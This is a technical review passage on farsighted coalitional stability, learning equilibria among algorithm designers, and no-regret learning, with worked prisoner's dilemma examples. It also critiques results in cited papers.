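These theories began as a fix for the stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944. One state dominates another if some player or group can move from the second to the first and everyone making the move prefers the first. In a stable set, no state dominates another, and every state outside the set is dominated by some state in it.

Suppose both players get 1 at state a. Row can move from a to b, where both get 0, and Column can move from b to c, where both get 2. There are no other moves. The stable set consists of a and c. It includes a because Row prefers a to b, so b doesn't dominate a. Yet Row has a reason to leave a, since Column will then move from b to c.

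In 1974, John Harsanyi objected that a group may leave a stable state only to provoke others into moving again. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, explain how this undermines the usual defence of stable sets, which is that a group gains nothing lasting by leaving if others will soon move again.

Indirect dominance takes this into account. State z indirectly dominates state x if a chain of moves leads from x to z and each player who moves prefers z to the state they move from. In the example, c indirectly dominates a. A move in the chain need not benefit the player immediately, whereas sequential stability requires a countermove to do so.

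### The largest consistent set

*Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1993) used indirect dominance to define a new solution concept for players who act publicly and can't make binding contracts. A set of states is consistent if it contains exactly those states from which every move is deterred. A move from x to y is deterred if play could then end at a state in the set that at least one mover doesn't prefer to x. That state may be y itself or any state that indirectly dominates y.

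The definition is circular, because whether one state is stable depends on which others are. Several sets may satisfy it, and Chwe's solution is the largest consistent set, which contains all the others. In a finite game, we can find it by elimination:

1. Work out which states indirectly dominate which, and treat every state as a candidate.
2. For each move from a candidate x to a state y, list the possible endings: y and the states that indirectly dominate y, leaving out any that are no longer candidates.
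3. Remove x if it has a move for which every possible ending is better than x for all the movers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing.

*Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance* (Kimya, 2022) cites a theorem by Licun Xue that the largest consistent set is nonempty unless the game has an infinite sequence of states in which each state indirectly dominates all the earlier ones. A finite game has no such sequence, because the sequence would have to repeat a state, and no state can indirectly dominate itself, since the first mover would have to prefer it to itself. Every finite game therefore has a nonempty largest consistent set, even without mixed strategies. However, the set may exclude nothing. In matching pennies, all four states survive because the loser always has to fear that the winner will switch in response.

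### The prisoner's dilemma

Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the largest consistent set for this game. If only one player can move at a time, each outcome with a lone defector dominates mutual cooperation, and mutual defection dominates both of those outcomes. Longer chains of moves add no further dominance relations. Any chain that ended in mutual cooperation would need a lone defector to give up a payoff of 5 for a payoff of 3.

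The first round of elimination, with the running payoffs, goes as follows:

| State | Move | Mover's payoff now | Mover's possible final payoffs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | Either defects | 3 | 5 or 1 | Stays |
| One cooperates alone | The cooperator defects | 0 | 1 | Removed |
| Both defect | Either cooperates | 1 | 0 or 1 | Stays |

In the second round, a defection from mutual cooperation can end only in mutual defection, which is still a deterrent. No more states are eliminated, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection form the largest consistent set. These two states also pass the sanction tests of conflict analysis.

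Now suppose the players can also move together. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they can jointly switch from defection to cooperation. The first round again removes only the outcomes with a lone defector. Mutual defection survives this round because the switch might still end with one player exploiting the other. Once those outcomes are gone, the switch can only end with each player getting 3, so the second round removes mutual defection. This leaves mutual cooperation as the only stable state, even though neither player has promised to stay there.

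This result depends heavily on ignoring payoffs along the way. If Row defects, Column can respond by defecting, and both can then return to cooperation. Row ends with the same 3 and so has no reason to defect. But if the players collected payoffs every round, Row would get 5, then 1, then 3 forever. The gain of 2 comes one round before the loss of 2, so defecting would leave Row better off at any discount factor below 1.

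### Ruling out too little

Chwe meant the largest consistent set to exclude only outcomes that can be excluded with confidence. The standard criticism is that it therefore keeps too many outcomes, since a single possible bad ending is enough to deter a move, even if nobody would choose that ending.

Suzuki and Muto found a severe case of this when they let each player choose a probability of cooperating, as a stand-in for a game with many degrees of cooperation. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, and the other payoffs are those of the running example. The largest consistent set then contains every pair of probabilities that gives both players at least 1, whether or not they can move together. Suppose both cooperate half the time and get 2.5 each. They could jointly switch to full cooperation and get 4, but Column might then drop back to one half, leaving Row with 2,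 and that possibility is enough to deter Row. The set's prediction was sharp in the basic game because players had only two actions. With finer choices, the set is about as permissive as the folk theorem.

The largest consistent set can be just as permissive when groups bargain over money. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, studied games in which each group can earn a certain total and share it among its members. If there are at least four players and merging two separate groups always raises their combined total, the largest consistent set contains every division of the total earned by all players together that gives each player at least what it could earn alone.

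### Optimism, pessimism and rational expectations

A farsighted stable set is a stable set defined with indirect dominance instead of direct dominance. Players are optimistic under this definition, because they leave a state if any chain of moves leads to a better ending within the set. They are pessimistic under the largest consistent set, which contains every farsighted stable set.

Kimya uses two small games to show that both attitudes can mislead. As before, Row can move from a, where both get 1, to b, where both get 0. Column then has two options.

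| Column's options at b (Row's payoff first) | Column's better option | Should Row leave a? | Largest consistent set | Farsighted stable set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 2 or 2, 8 | 2, 8 | Yes | Keeps a | Excludes a |
| 2, 2 or 0, 8 | 0, 8 | No | Keeps a | Excludes a |

Each concept gives the same answer in both games, so each is wrong once.

Optimism does narrow the prediction for graded cooperation. If Suzuki and Muto's players can move together, a farsighted stable set normally consists of a single efficient outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Two exceptional sets each contain mutual defection and an efficient outcome that gives one player only 1. The efficient outcome need not be fair. If Row cooperates half the time and Column always cooperates, Row gets 4.5 and Column gets 2, and that outcome alone is a farsighted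 stable set. Without joint moves, every outcome that gives both players at least 1 belongs to some farsighted stable set.

Ray and Vohra (2015) corrected a different fault. Harsanyi had let a group that moved also dictate the payoffs of everyone outside it. Removing this power can reverse the prediction in bargaining games. Harsanyi's sets exclude any division that gives every smaller group strictly more than it could earn by itself, but under Ray and Vohra's definition each such division forms a farsighted stable set on its own. The problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player controls only its own action.

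In *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, Dutta and Vohra (2017) regard optimism and pessimism as equally arbitrary. They give all players one shared expectation, which specifies for each state who will move next and where, or that nobody will. If nobody is expected to move, it must be true that no group could gain by moving, given what would follow. If someone is expected to move, everyone who moves along the expected path must end up better off, and no mover may have a better option. The solution is the set of states at which nobody is expected to move.

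Sharing the same expectation matters even when every player chooses well. In one of their examples, two different states both lead to a third, where a player must pick one of two endings. The farsighted stable set excludes both starting states, which makes sense only if players expect a different pick depending on where play started. The largest consistent set includes both, which also requires the expected pick to depend on the starting state. If players share a single expectation about the pick, exactly one starting state is stable, and the expected pick determines which.

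These refinements change nothing in the basic prisoner's dilemma. Kimya proved that the two older concepts agree whenever every indirect dominance is also direct and no chain of dominance goes on forever. The game meets both conditions if players can only move individually. If they can also move jointly, the conditions fail, but the concepts still agree.

The refinements do not always exist. In one example, two of three people will share a room. The first would rather live with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, so the person left out can always tempt one of the others away. This game has no farsighted stable set and no solution of the kind Dutta and Vohra define, but its largest consistent set contains all three pairings.

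We still don't know how often the requirement to choose the best move matters. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2019) gives conditions under which a farsighted stable set already satisfies it. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma in the earlier paper's proof and an extra condition under which the lemma holds.

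### How much foresight?

Unlimited foresight is a strong assumption. In *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*, Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch studied players who form and cut links with one another and look only K moves ahead, where K can be varied. These players have no reason to leave a horizon-K farsighted set. From any network outside the set, a sequence of farsighted improvements, each at most K moves long, leads into it. No smaller set may meet both conditions. In their 2014 working paper, they proved that such a set exists for every K. With K = 1, it consists of the networks that short-sighted improvements can reach but never escape from.

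Some predictions require much more foresight than others. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, in *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks*, find that n criminals who look at least n − 1 moves ahead can settle on a network that links all of them. For firms that collaborate on research, *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (2023) finds that two groups of nearly equal size are stable at every horizon from two moves up. The prediction under full foresight is instead that one group contains three-quarters of the firms.

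The experiments that Madani and Hipel cited support the shorter horizons, and Kimya cites work by Kirchsteiger and colleagues as evidence that people differ in foresight. The prediction about research firms therefore seems more reliable than the one about criminals, at least for large gangs.

More foresight can either narrow or widen the set of predicted outcomes. *Limited Farsightedness in the Housing Matching Model* (Herings and van Ravenswaaij, 2025) studies people who trade houses. In this model, short-sighted concepts often allow several final allocations, while farsighted ones allow only one. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies voting rules that voters can use to replace the rule itself. Here foresight makes more rules stable, just as it adds mutual cooperation to the stable outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma with single moves.

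### Shaping as a chain of moves

Opponent shaping often means accepting a loss now to influence what the other player learns to do. Indirect dominance can represent this, as in Shoham and colleagues' teaching game, where (Down, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium.

If Row moves to Up, its payoff drops from 2 to 1, but Column then gains by moving to Right, which raises Row's payoff to 3. So (Up, Right) indirectly dominates the Nash equilibrium. It also indirectly dominates the other two outcomes, and {(Up, Right)} is the only farsighted stable set.

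The largest consistent set also keeps (Down, Left), because Row might return to Down before Column responds. In Dutta and Vohra's approach, only (Up, Right) is stable if everyone expects Column to make the next move after Row plays Up, but (Down, Left) is also stable if everyone expects Row to return to Down first. Row can therefore teach Column to play Right only if both players expect Row to keep playing Up until Column responds.

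Column's step in this chain immediately improves its own payoff, so a naive learner would take it. The prisoner's dilemma has no such chain towards cooperation, because a naive Column gains by defecting whatever Row does. To shape Column, Row needs a policy that responds to Column's behaviour, so the model's states would have to be policies instead of single actions.

A shaper that maximises its reward after the other player's learning has settled also judges its steps by where they lead. But farsighted stability, like sequential stability, assumes that players know one another's preferences. It also assumes that they choose each move deliberately, whereas a gradient learner takes many small steps without planning a route. Players also don't learn from a chain of moves, so a player that returns to an earlier state has the same options and expectations as before, but a learner that has just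 been exploited may respond differently the next time.

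## When the learning rules themselves must be in equilibrium

One way to judge stability among learners is to apply the Nash condition to their learning rules, so that no player would gain by switching rules while the others keep theirs. A learner's rule includes any change in how it responds after being exploited. This idea underlies efficient learning equilibrium, where the players don't know the payoffs at the start and have to learn them quickly, and active equilibrium, where only the long-run average payoff counts.

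### An algorithm as a designer's move

*Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) opens by criticizing research on learning in games for typically showing that play converges to an equilibrium if everyone adopts a certain rule, without checking whether anyone would want to adopt it. In a longer paper with the same title, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) accept this approach for describing people, who are all built alike. But artificial agents have different designers, and each designer's choice of algorithm is a move in a game against the other designers.

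Standard algorithms can fail the test badly. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. In Shoham and colleagues' teaching game, Row gets 2 if both players use fictitious play, but 3 if it always plays Up. Changing the payoffs can make this gain arbitrarily large. Suppose that when Column plays Right, Row gets x for Up and x + 1 for Down. Down is still Row's better action in both columns, so two fictitious players still end up with 2 for Row, but a Row that always plays Up gets x.

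In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) study the ratio of the most a player can get by deviating from an algorithm to what it gets by following it. They prove that this ratio has no upper limit for fictitious play or for regret matching, a standard regret-minimising algorithm. They also build variants of both that punish deviators, and prove that under mild conditions no player gains by deviating from these variants.

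### What the definition requires

Suppose two players with k actions each repeatedly play a game whose payoffs neither knows. They have perfect monitoring, which here means that both see both actions and both payoffs after each round. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium for a class of games if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching algorithms, whichever game in the class they are playing. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this requirement individual rationality. The definition doesn't assign probabilities to the possible games.

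Their second requirement, efficiency, sets time limits. For any tolerance ε above 0 and any failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there must be a number of rounds T that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and k, such that:

- If both players follow their algorithms for T rounds or more, each averages at least its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, minus ε.
- If one player deviates, then T or more rounds later its average is at most ε higher than it would have been, except with probability at most δ.

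The second limit excludes threats that would take exponentially long to harm the agent, because a designer would reasonably ignore a punishment that comes after the agent has stopped operating.

### Explore, play, punish

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that an efficient learning equilibrium exists for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring, by constructing one:

1. Player 1 plays its first action k times, then its second action k times, and so on. Meanwhile player 2 runs through its whole list of actions k times. After k² rounds they have seen every combination.
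2. Both compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they have uncovered, using a shared rule to pick one if there are several, and play it from then on.
3. If a player departs from the exploration schedule, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and tries to hold the deviator to its minimax value.

In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, exploration takes four rounds. Row cooperates twice and then defects twice, while Column alternates, so Row earns 3, 0, 5 and 1. The only Nash equilibrium of the single round is mutual defection, so both players defect in every later round. The algorithms satisfy every part of the definition but lead to the worst outcome for the pair.

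Punishment is the hard part, because a deviator may leave some payoffs unexplored. The punisher assumes that each unseen combination of actions gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, here 0. It then plays the mix of actions that minimises the deviator's maximum expected payoff under these assumptions, and corrects them whenever it sees a new combination. If a round reveals nothing new, the deviator's expected payoff in that round is at most its minimax value. There are only k² combinations to reveal, so the deviator soon has no way to exceed that value in expectation.

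Suppose Row defects in the first round and gets 5. Column assumes that Row gets 0 from everything else, so Column defects. Row defects again and gets 1, which is still less than 5, so Column keeps defecting. Row gets 8 over the first four rounds, compared with 9 for complying, and after that it gets 1 per round either way.

Row does slightly better by cooperating once and deviating in the second round. If Column remembers what it has seen, it knows that Row gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and it assumes 0 for the other two outcomes. Column's best mix under these assumptions is to cooperate a quarter of the time. Row keeps defecting until Column happens to cooperate, collects 5 once, and gets 1 in every later round. In total, Row gets 1 more than it would by complying. This gain is negligible when averaged over many rounds, but it shows why the definition needs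 the tolerance ε when the Nash payoff equals the minimax value.

The polynomial limits apply to the number of rounds played, not computing time, and step 2 may be intractable in large games. With three or more players, the punishers may also need a way to communicate so that they can randomise as a single player would.

### When the other player's payoffs are hidden

Perfect monitoring is a demanding assumption. Suppose each player sees the other's actions but not the other's payoffs, and the game could be either of these:

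| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

Row's payoffs are the same in both games. In game 1, Column prefers Right whatever Row does, and Row's best reply is Down, so the only equilibrium gives Row 1 and Column 500. In game 2, Column always prefers Left, and Row's best reply is Up, which gives Row 6 and Column 9. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to reach these outcomes almost all the time, because no other outcome gives Column 500 in game 1 or Row 6 in game 2.

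But when the game is game 2, Column can behave exactly as its algorithm would in game 1. Row cannot tell the games apart, so it learns to play Down. Column then gets 10 instead of 9, and Row gets 1 instead of 6. Since Column gains by pretending the game is game 1, no efficient learning equilibrium exists for a class that contains both games.

This proof depends on Row never getting evidence about which game it is in. *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2020) studies players who receive noisy private signals about an unknown state of the world. For almost all signal distributions, the players can eventually learn the state together, and a folk theorem holds for equilibria that are stable whatever the state.

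Learning rules can also be in equilibrium when players can't see each other's payoffs, provided the game is a common-interest game, where both always receive the same payoff. Each player acts at random for long enough that every combination of actions has likely been played, which takes on the order of k⁴ log(k²/δ) rounds. Each then repeats the action it was using when it first received its highest payoff. Because their payoffs are identical, both players pick the same round, and neither could gain by deviating from the best outcome in the game. This works even if they can't see each other's actions.

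Symmetric games also have efficient learning equilibria even when players can't see each other's payoffs, since each player can infer the other's payoffs from its own. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) presents a cooperative algorithm that is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, and extends the idea to games with changing states.

### Aiming for the largest total

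Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a Pareto version, in which the players aim for the largest total payoff instead of a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the largest total, 6. The algorithms explore for four rounds and then cooperate. If one player deviates, the other defects forever, so the deviator averages 1 in the long run instead of 3.

Their existence theorem for this version assumes perfect monitoring and side payments, which let players transfer payoff to each other. Without side payments, maximizing the total payoff might leave one player with less than it could secure alone. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need them because both players gain equally from cooperating.

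The payment in the published proof sketch is sometimes too small. Suppose the outcome with the largest total payoff gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 8 and 0, and they can guarantee themselves 2 and 3. The total exceeds the sum of the guarantees by 3, and the proof has player 1 pay player 2 half of that, 1.5. Player 2 would then get 1.5 and would rather take its guaranteed 3. The theorem still holds if player 1 instead pays half the difference between the two players' gains over their guarantees. Those gains are 6 and −3, so the payment is 4.5, and both players end up 1.5 above what they could guarantee.

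The Pareto version extends to stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect which of several games they play next. The players must have perfect monitoring and know roughly how long the best joint policy takes to approach its long-run average.

### Recovering from mistakes

These algorithms are fragile because a single mistake can trigger permanent punishment. *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, requires that the algorithms remain in learning equilibrium after the players act arbitrarily for any finite number of rounds. This requirement is close to subgame perfection, applied to players who don't know the game.

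One example fails the test. Both players alternate between two actions for an average payoff of 3, and if anything unexpected happens, they switch permanently to a third action that gives both of them 0. Neither player gains by deviating from this plan. But if both play the third action by mistake in the first round, they keep playing it, and in one of the two possible games a player could then get 1 per round by abandoning its algorithm.

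The positive result concerns repeated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders know their own valuations and see only the winning bid and how many bidders made it. In the MaxBid algorithm, a bidder bids one more than the highest rival bid it remembers, up to one less than its valuation, and lowers its bid if it remembers no competition. If two bidders have valuations of 7 and 5, their bids rise together until the bidder with the higher valuation wins every auction at 5, for a profit of 2.

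Whether the algorithms are in learning equilibrium depends on how much the bidders remember. If the first bidder remembers only one round, the second can bid 1, 1, 3 over and over, winning every third auction at 3 and averaging 2/3 instead of 0. The algorithms are in learning equilibrium if memory grows without limit. To be robust, the bidders must also eventually forget old rounds, or an early mistake could distort their bids forever. Remembering the most recent half of all rounds satisfies both conditions.

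### Active equilibrium

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer et al., 2022) builds the learning rule into the description of the game. Its active Markov game is a stochastic game in which each player i also has parameters θᵢ, which determine its current policy, and an update function Uᵢ. In each round, the players act and receive their payoffs, and the game moves to the next state. Uᵢ then gives the probability of each possible new θᵢ, given the old one and what player i has just experienced. Each player's actions are part of what the others experience, so a player can influence the others' future policies.

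The state and all the players' parameters together form a Markov process, in which the future depends only on the present. Kim and colleagues describe its long-run behaviour with a stationary k-periodic distribution, where k is now the length of a cycle. This distribution gives the probability of every combination of state and parameters at each phase of the cycle, and these probabilities repeat every k rounds. If k is 1, they are the same in every round. For example, two players who switch together between two actions have a k of 2.

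Write ρᵢ for player i's average payoff over this cycle. An active equilibrium consists of parameters θ* and update functions U* such that, for every player i, every starting state and every alternative θᵢ and Uᵢ,

ρᵢ(θᵢ*, Uᵢ*, θ₋ᵢ*, U₋ᵢ*) ≥ ρᵢ(θᵢ, Uᵢ, θ₋ᵢ*, U₋ᵢ*),

where −i stands for all the other players. A deviator may change both its initial policy and the way it learns. The others keep their initial policies and learning rules, but their later policies can change in response.

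This condition applies to one particular game. It sets no time limit, so a rule may take arbitrarily long to reach its final behaviour. Kim and colleagues don't prove that active equilibria always exist. In an ordinary repeated game, existence is easy to show, because each player can play their part of a single-round Nash equilibrium and never update. That argument doesn't carry over to stochastic games in general. Brafman and Tennenholtz restricted their results on stochastic games to the Pareto version because they knew of no general proof that Nash equilibria exist in stochastic games when players care about long-run average payoffs.

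The long-run outcome of learning can depend on its starting point. Kim and colleagues analysed a prisoner's dilemma against a Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action from the payoffs it has received. If the Q-learner always picks the action that currently looks best, then for some initial estimates its opponent can do no better in the long run than mutual defection. If it keeps exploring, but gradually less, the initial estimates make no difference. More generally, they proved that random noise in the updates can make the long-run distribution unique for a given set of update functions. It remains open which update functions the players should choose.

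### How FURTHER performed

Kim and colleagues also built an algorithm called FURTHER. It uses the other players' actions to infer their current policies and how those policies are changing, and it learns the policy with the highest long-run average payoff. Using 20 random seeds per experiment, they compared it with LILI, which also models other players' learning but discounts future payoffs, and MASAC, which treats the others' policies as fixed.

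One test was Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If they choose the same concert, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose differently, both get 0. FURTHER played the role that prefers Bach, against a Q-learner that initially favoured Stravinsky. It kept choosing Bach, earning 0 until the Q-learner switched to Bach and 2 per round afterwards. LILI often ended up choosing Stravinsky, for a payoff of 1.

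| Test | Result for FURTHER |
| --- | --- |
| Bach or Stravinsky against a Q-learner | Consistently reached its preferred equilibrium |
| Coordination game against a copy of itself | Consistently reached the better of two equilibria |
| Matching pennies | Earned more than LILI and MASAC |
| Simulated sumo between four-legged robots | Won 60.6% against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC |
| Battle between two teams of 25 | Outperformed LILI |

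These results are good evidence that looking further ahead helps an agent influence other learners. They are much weaker evidence about active equilibrium, because FURTHER optimises a single policy for itself and doesn't search over its own update functions, and the experiments used a cycle length of 1. FURTHER was tested against itself only in a game where both players had identical payoffs, so we don't know what two copies would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

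### Are active equilibria better than Nash equilibria?

In a second paper, *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022), Kim, Riemer and colleagues argue that active equilibrium is the better concept for learning agents. They compare the two concepts in three games and find that active equilibria yield higher payoffs or divide them more fairly.

Their first game is a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds. They exclude the infinite version because the folk theorem gives it infinitely many Nash equilibria. They then present tit-for-tat as an active equilibrium, with an update function that copies the opponent's last move. But with the payoffs in their paper, a player who knows which round is last can raise its payoff in that round from −1 to 0 by defecting. Tit-for-tat is an active equilibrium only because they define a player's objective as its average payoff as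 the number of rounds goes to infinity. With that objective, two tit-for-tat players are also in Nash equilibrium in the ordinary repeated game.

The second game is Bach or Stravinsky. Always choosing the same composer is unfair to one player, and the mixed-strategy equilibrium gives each player only 2/3. In the active equilibrium, the players alternate between the two concerts and average 3/2 each. But alternating is already a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even with a known last round, because each player's choice in every round is the best reply to the other's. A player who departs from the schedule earns nothing in that round.

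In the third game, two players choose A or B and get nothing unless they match. Matching on A gives each player 2 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and matching on B gives the reverse. Kim and colleagues report that always playing A averages 2/3, but the correct average is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. Each player would average 2/3 if both used the mixed equilibrium of every round. The paper's active equilibrium switches between A and B and averages 2, so its advantage over always playing A is 1/2, not 4/3. Players who can count rounds can follow the same schedule in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

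| Game | Equilibria with fixed actions | Active equilibrium | Also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (running payoffs) | 1 each | 3 each | Yes, with no last round |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3/2 each | Yes |
| Alternating payoffs | 3/2 each | 2 each | Yes |

So the advantage is only over stationary strategies, which here means playing the same action, or the same mix of actions, in every round. Even this advantage depends on how we define the game's state. In the experiments with FURTHER, the state of a repeated game includes the previous round's actions, so tit-for-tat is a fixed policy that a player can use without updating anything.

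Active equilibrium may still be useful for studying systems with a particular set of possible update functions, since it limits the search to strategies that such learners can carry out. But neither of Kim and colleagues' papers gives a general method for finding one.

### Too many equilibria among learning rules

Like the folk theorem, both concepts allow a wide range of outcomes. In an efficient learning equilibrium, the players can aim for any feasible pair of average payoffs above their minimax values, as long as each player gets at least roughly its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this extra condition excludes nothing, because each player's Nash payoff and minimax value are both 1.

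Active equilibrium is just as permissive. It can sustain the same unfair arrangement as the folk theorem, in which Row defects in every second round and Column still averages 1.5. Suppose each player's parameters have three settings, one for cooperative rounds, one for exploitative rounds and one for punishment. The update function switches between the first two while both players follow the plan. If either departs from it, both switch to punishment and defect forever. The player who departed then averages at most 1, so neither gains by deviating. Two players who always defect and never update are also in active equilibrium.

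This causes trouble when designers choose separately. Suppose Row's designer aims for the unfair arrangement and Column's designer aims for mutual cooperation, and each algorithm permanently punishes any departure from its own plan. The first time Row defects, Column treats it as a deviation and starts defecting. Both then get 1 forever, although each algorithm would have been in equilibrium with a partner built for the same plan.

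In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Riché and Clifton therefore want designers to coordinate on a welfare function, which scores each combination of payoffs, for example by adding them up. Their learning tit-for-tat algorithm aims for the highest score and punishes a partner it detects doing something else. Agreeing on a welfare function is easy in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious choice. But many situations have several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently, as Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. In those situations, each designer has a reason to favour the welfare function that picks the outcome they prefer.

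## Choosing which no-regret algorithm to play

Designers who can't agree on a joint plan might prefer an algorithm that performs reasonably well whatever the other players do. No-regret algorithms have such a guarantee. But the guarantee takes the other players' moves as given, and a learning-aware opponent may choose its moves to exploit the algorithm.

### Two kinds of regret

The usual measure of regret, which looks back at the best single action, is called external regret. Swap regret makes a finer comparison. For each action a, it asks what the player would have earned by playing some other action f(a) in exactly the rounds where it played a. If aₜ is the player's action in round t, bₜ is what the others did, and u is the player's payoff, then:

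- External regret is the maximum, over single actions a, of Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].
- Swap regret is the maximum, over replacement rules f, of Σₜ [u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

External regret is measured only against rules f that always pick the same replacement, so swap regret is never smaller. An algorithm is no-regret if its external regret per round shrinks to zero however the other players act, and no-swap-regret if the same holds for swap regret.

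Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret algorithm that makes an action exponentially more likely as its total past payoff grows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, the algorithm's expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n). A player can build a no-swap-regret algorithm from k copies of multiplicative weights, with each copy responsible for the rounds in which the player takes one particular action.

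Each kind of regret corresponds to an equilibrium. Both equilibria can be described with a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part. The mediator's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by disobeying after hearing its part, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action. If the mediator draws a past round at random, its probabilities are the frequencies of past play. These frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has external regret, and a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has swap regret.

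### How little this predicts

Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and −6 for each player in a tie.

| Long-run play | Average payoff | Strictest equilibrium it satisfies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both throw at random, independently | −2 | Nash |
| All six untied pairs, equally often | 0 | Correlated |
| Only paper against scissors, each player throwing paper half the time | 0 | Coarse correlated |

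In the last row, a player told to throw paper knows the other player is throwing scissors, so it should throw rock. But always throwing rock would also average 0, so the player has no external regret.

In Bach or Stravinsky, a player's average payoff in a correlated equilibrium can be anything from 2/3 to 2. Coarse correlated equilibrium can allow a much wider range of outcomes. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in one pricing game, coarse correlated equilibria can keep both sellers' prices above any chosen level. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) shows that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-seller market, some pair of no-regret learners reaches it. The learners follow a schedule that plays each pair of prices as often as the equilibrium does, and each switches to a standard algorithm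 if the other departs from the schedule.

The prediction for the prisoner's dilemma is precise but bad for both players. They both defect, because in hindsight defecting would always have paid more. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated a version that pays each player 0.9 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection. Over 1,000 rounds, every pairing of multiplicative weights and a no-swap-regret algorithm averaged 0.11 per player.

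### Steering a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how an optimiser should play against a learner whose algorithm it knows. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could get in a single round if it publicly committed to a mixed strategy and the learner chose a best response. The optimiser can get almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions. It does this by playing a mixed strategy close to the Stackelberg commitment in every round, so that the learner learns to play the best response.

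Against multiplicative weights and similar algorithms, the optimiser can sometimes do better. Deng and colleagues' example has a small adjustable payoff, set here to 0.1. The optimiser's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the optimiser more than 0 on average.

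Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights behaves much like this learner over long runs.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's running total | Learner's running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0 |
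| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

Playing Middle would have lost the learner 500 in the first half, so Middle's total doesn't catch up until the end. The optimiser averages 0.9 per round, and this approaches 1 as the adjustable payoff shrinks. The learner has no external regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. But playing Middle instead of Right would have earned it 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

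A no-swap-regret learner would soon switch from Right to Middle, because it judges Right only by the rounds in which it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that no optimiser can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. This is because, over the rounds in which the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average behaviour in those rounds, so the optimiser can't average much more than the Stackelberg value over them.

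When the learner has only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no external regret implies no swap regret, so multiplicative weights is also safe from this kind of manipulation.

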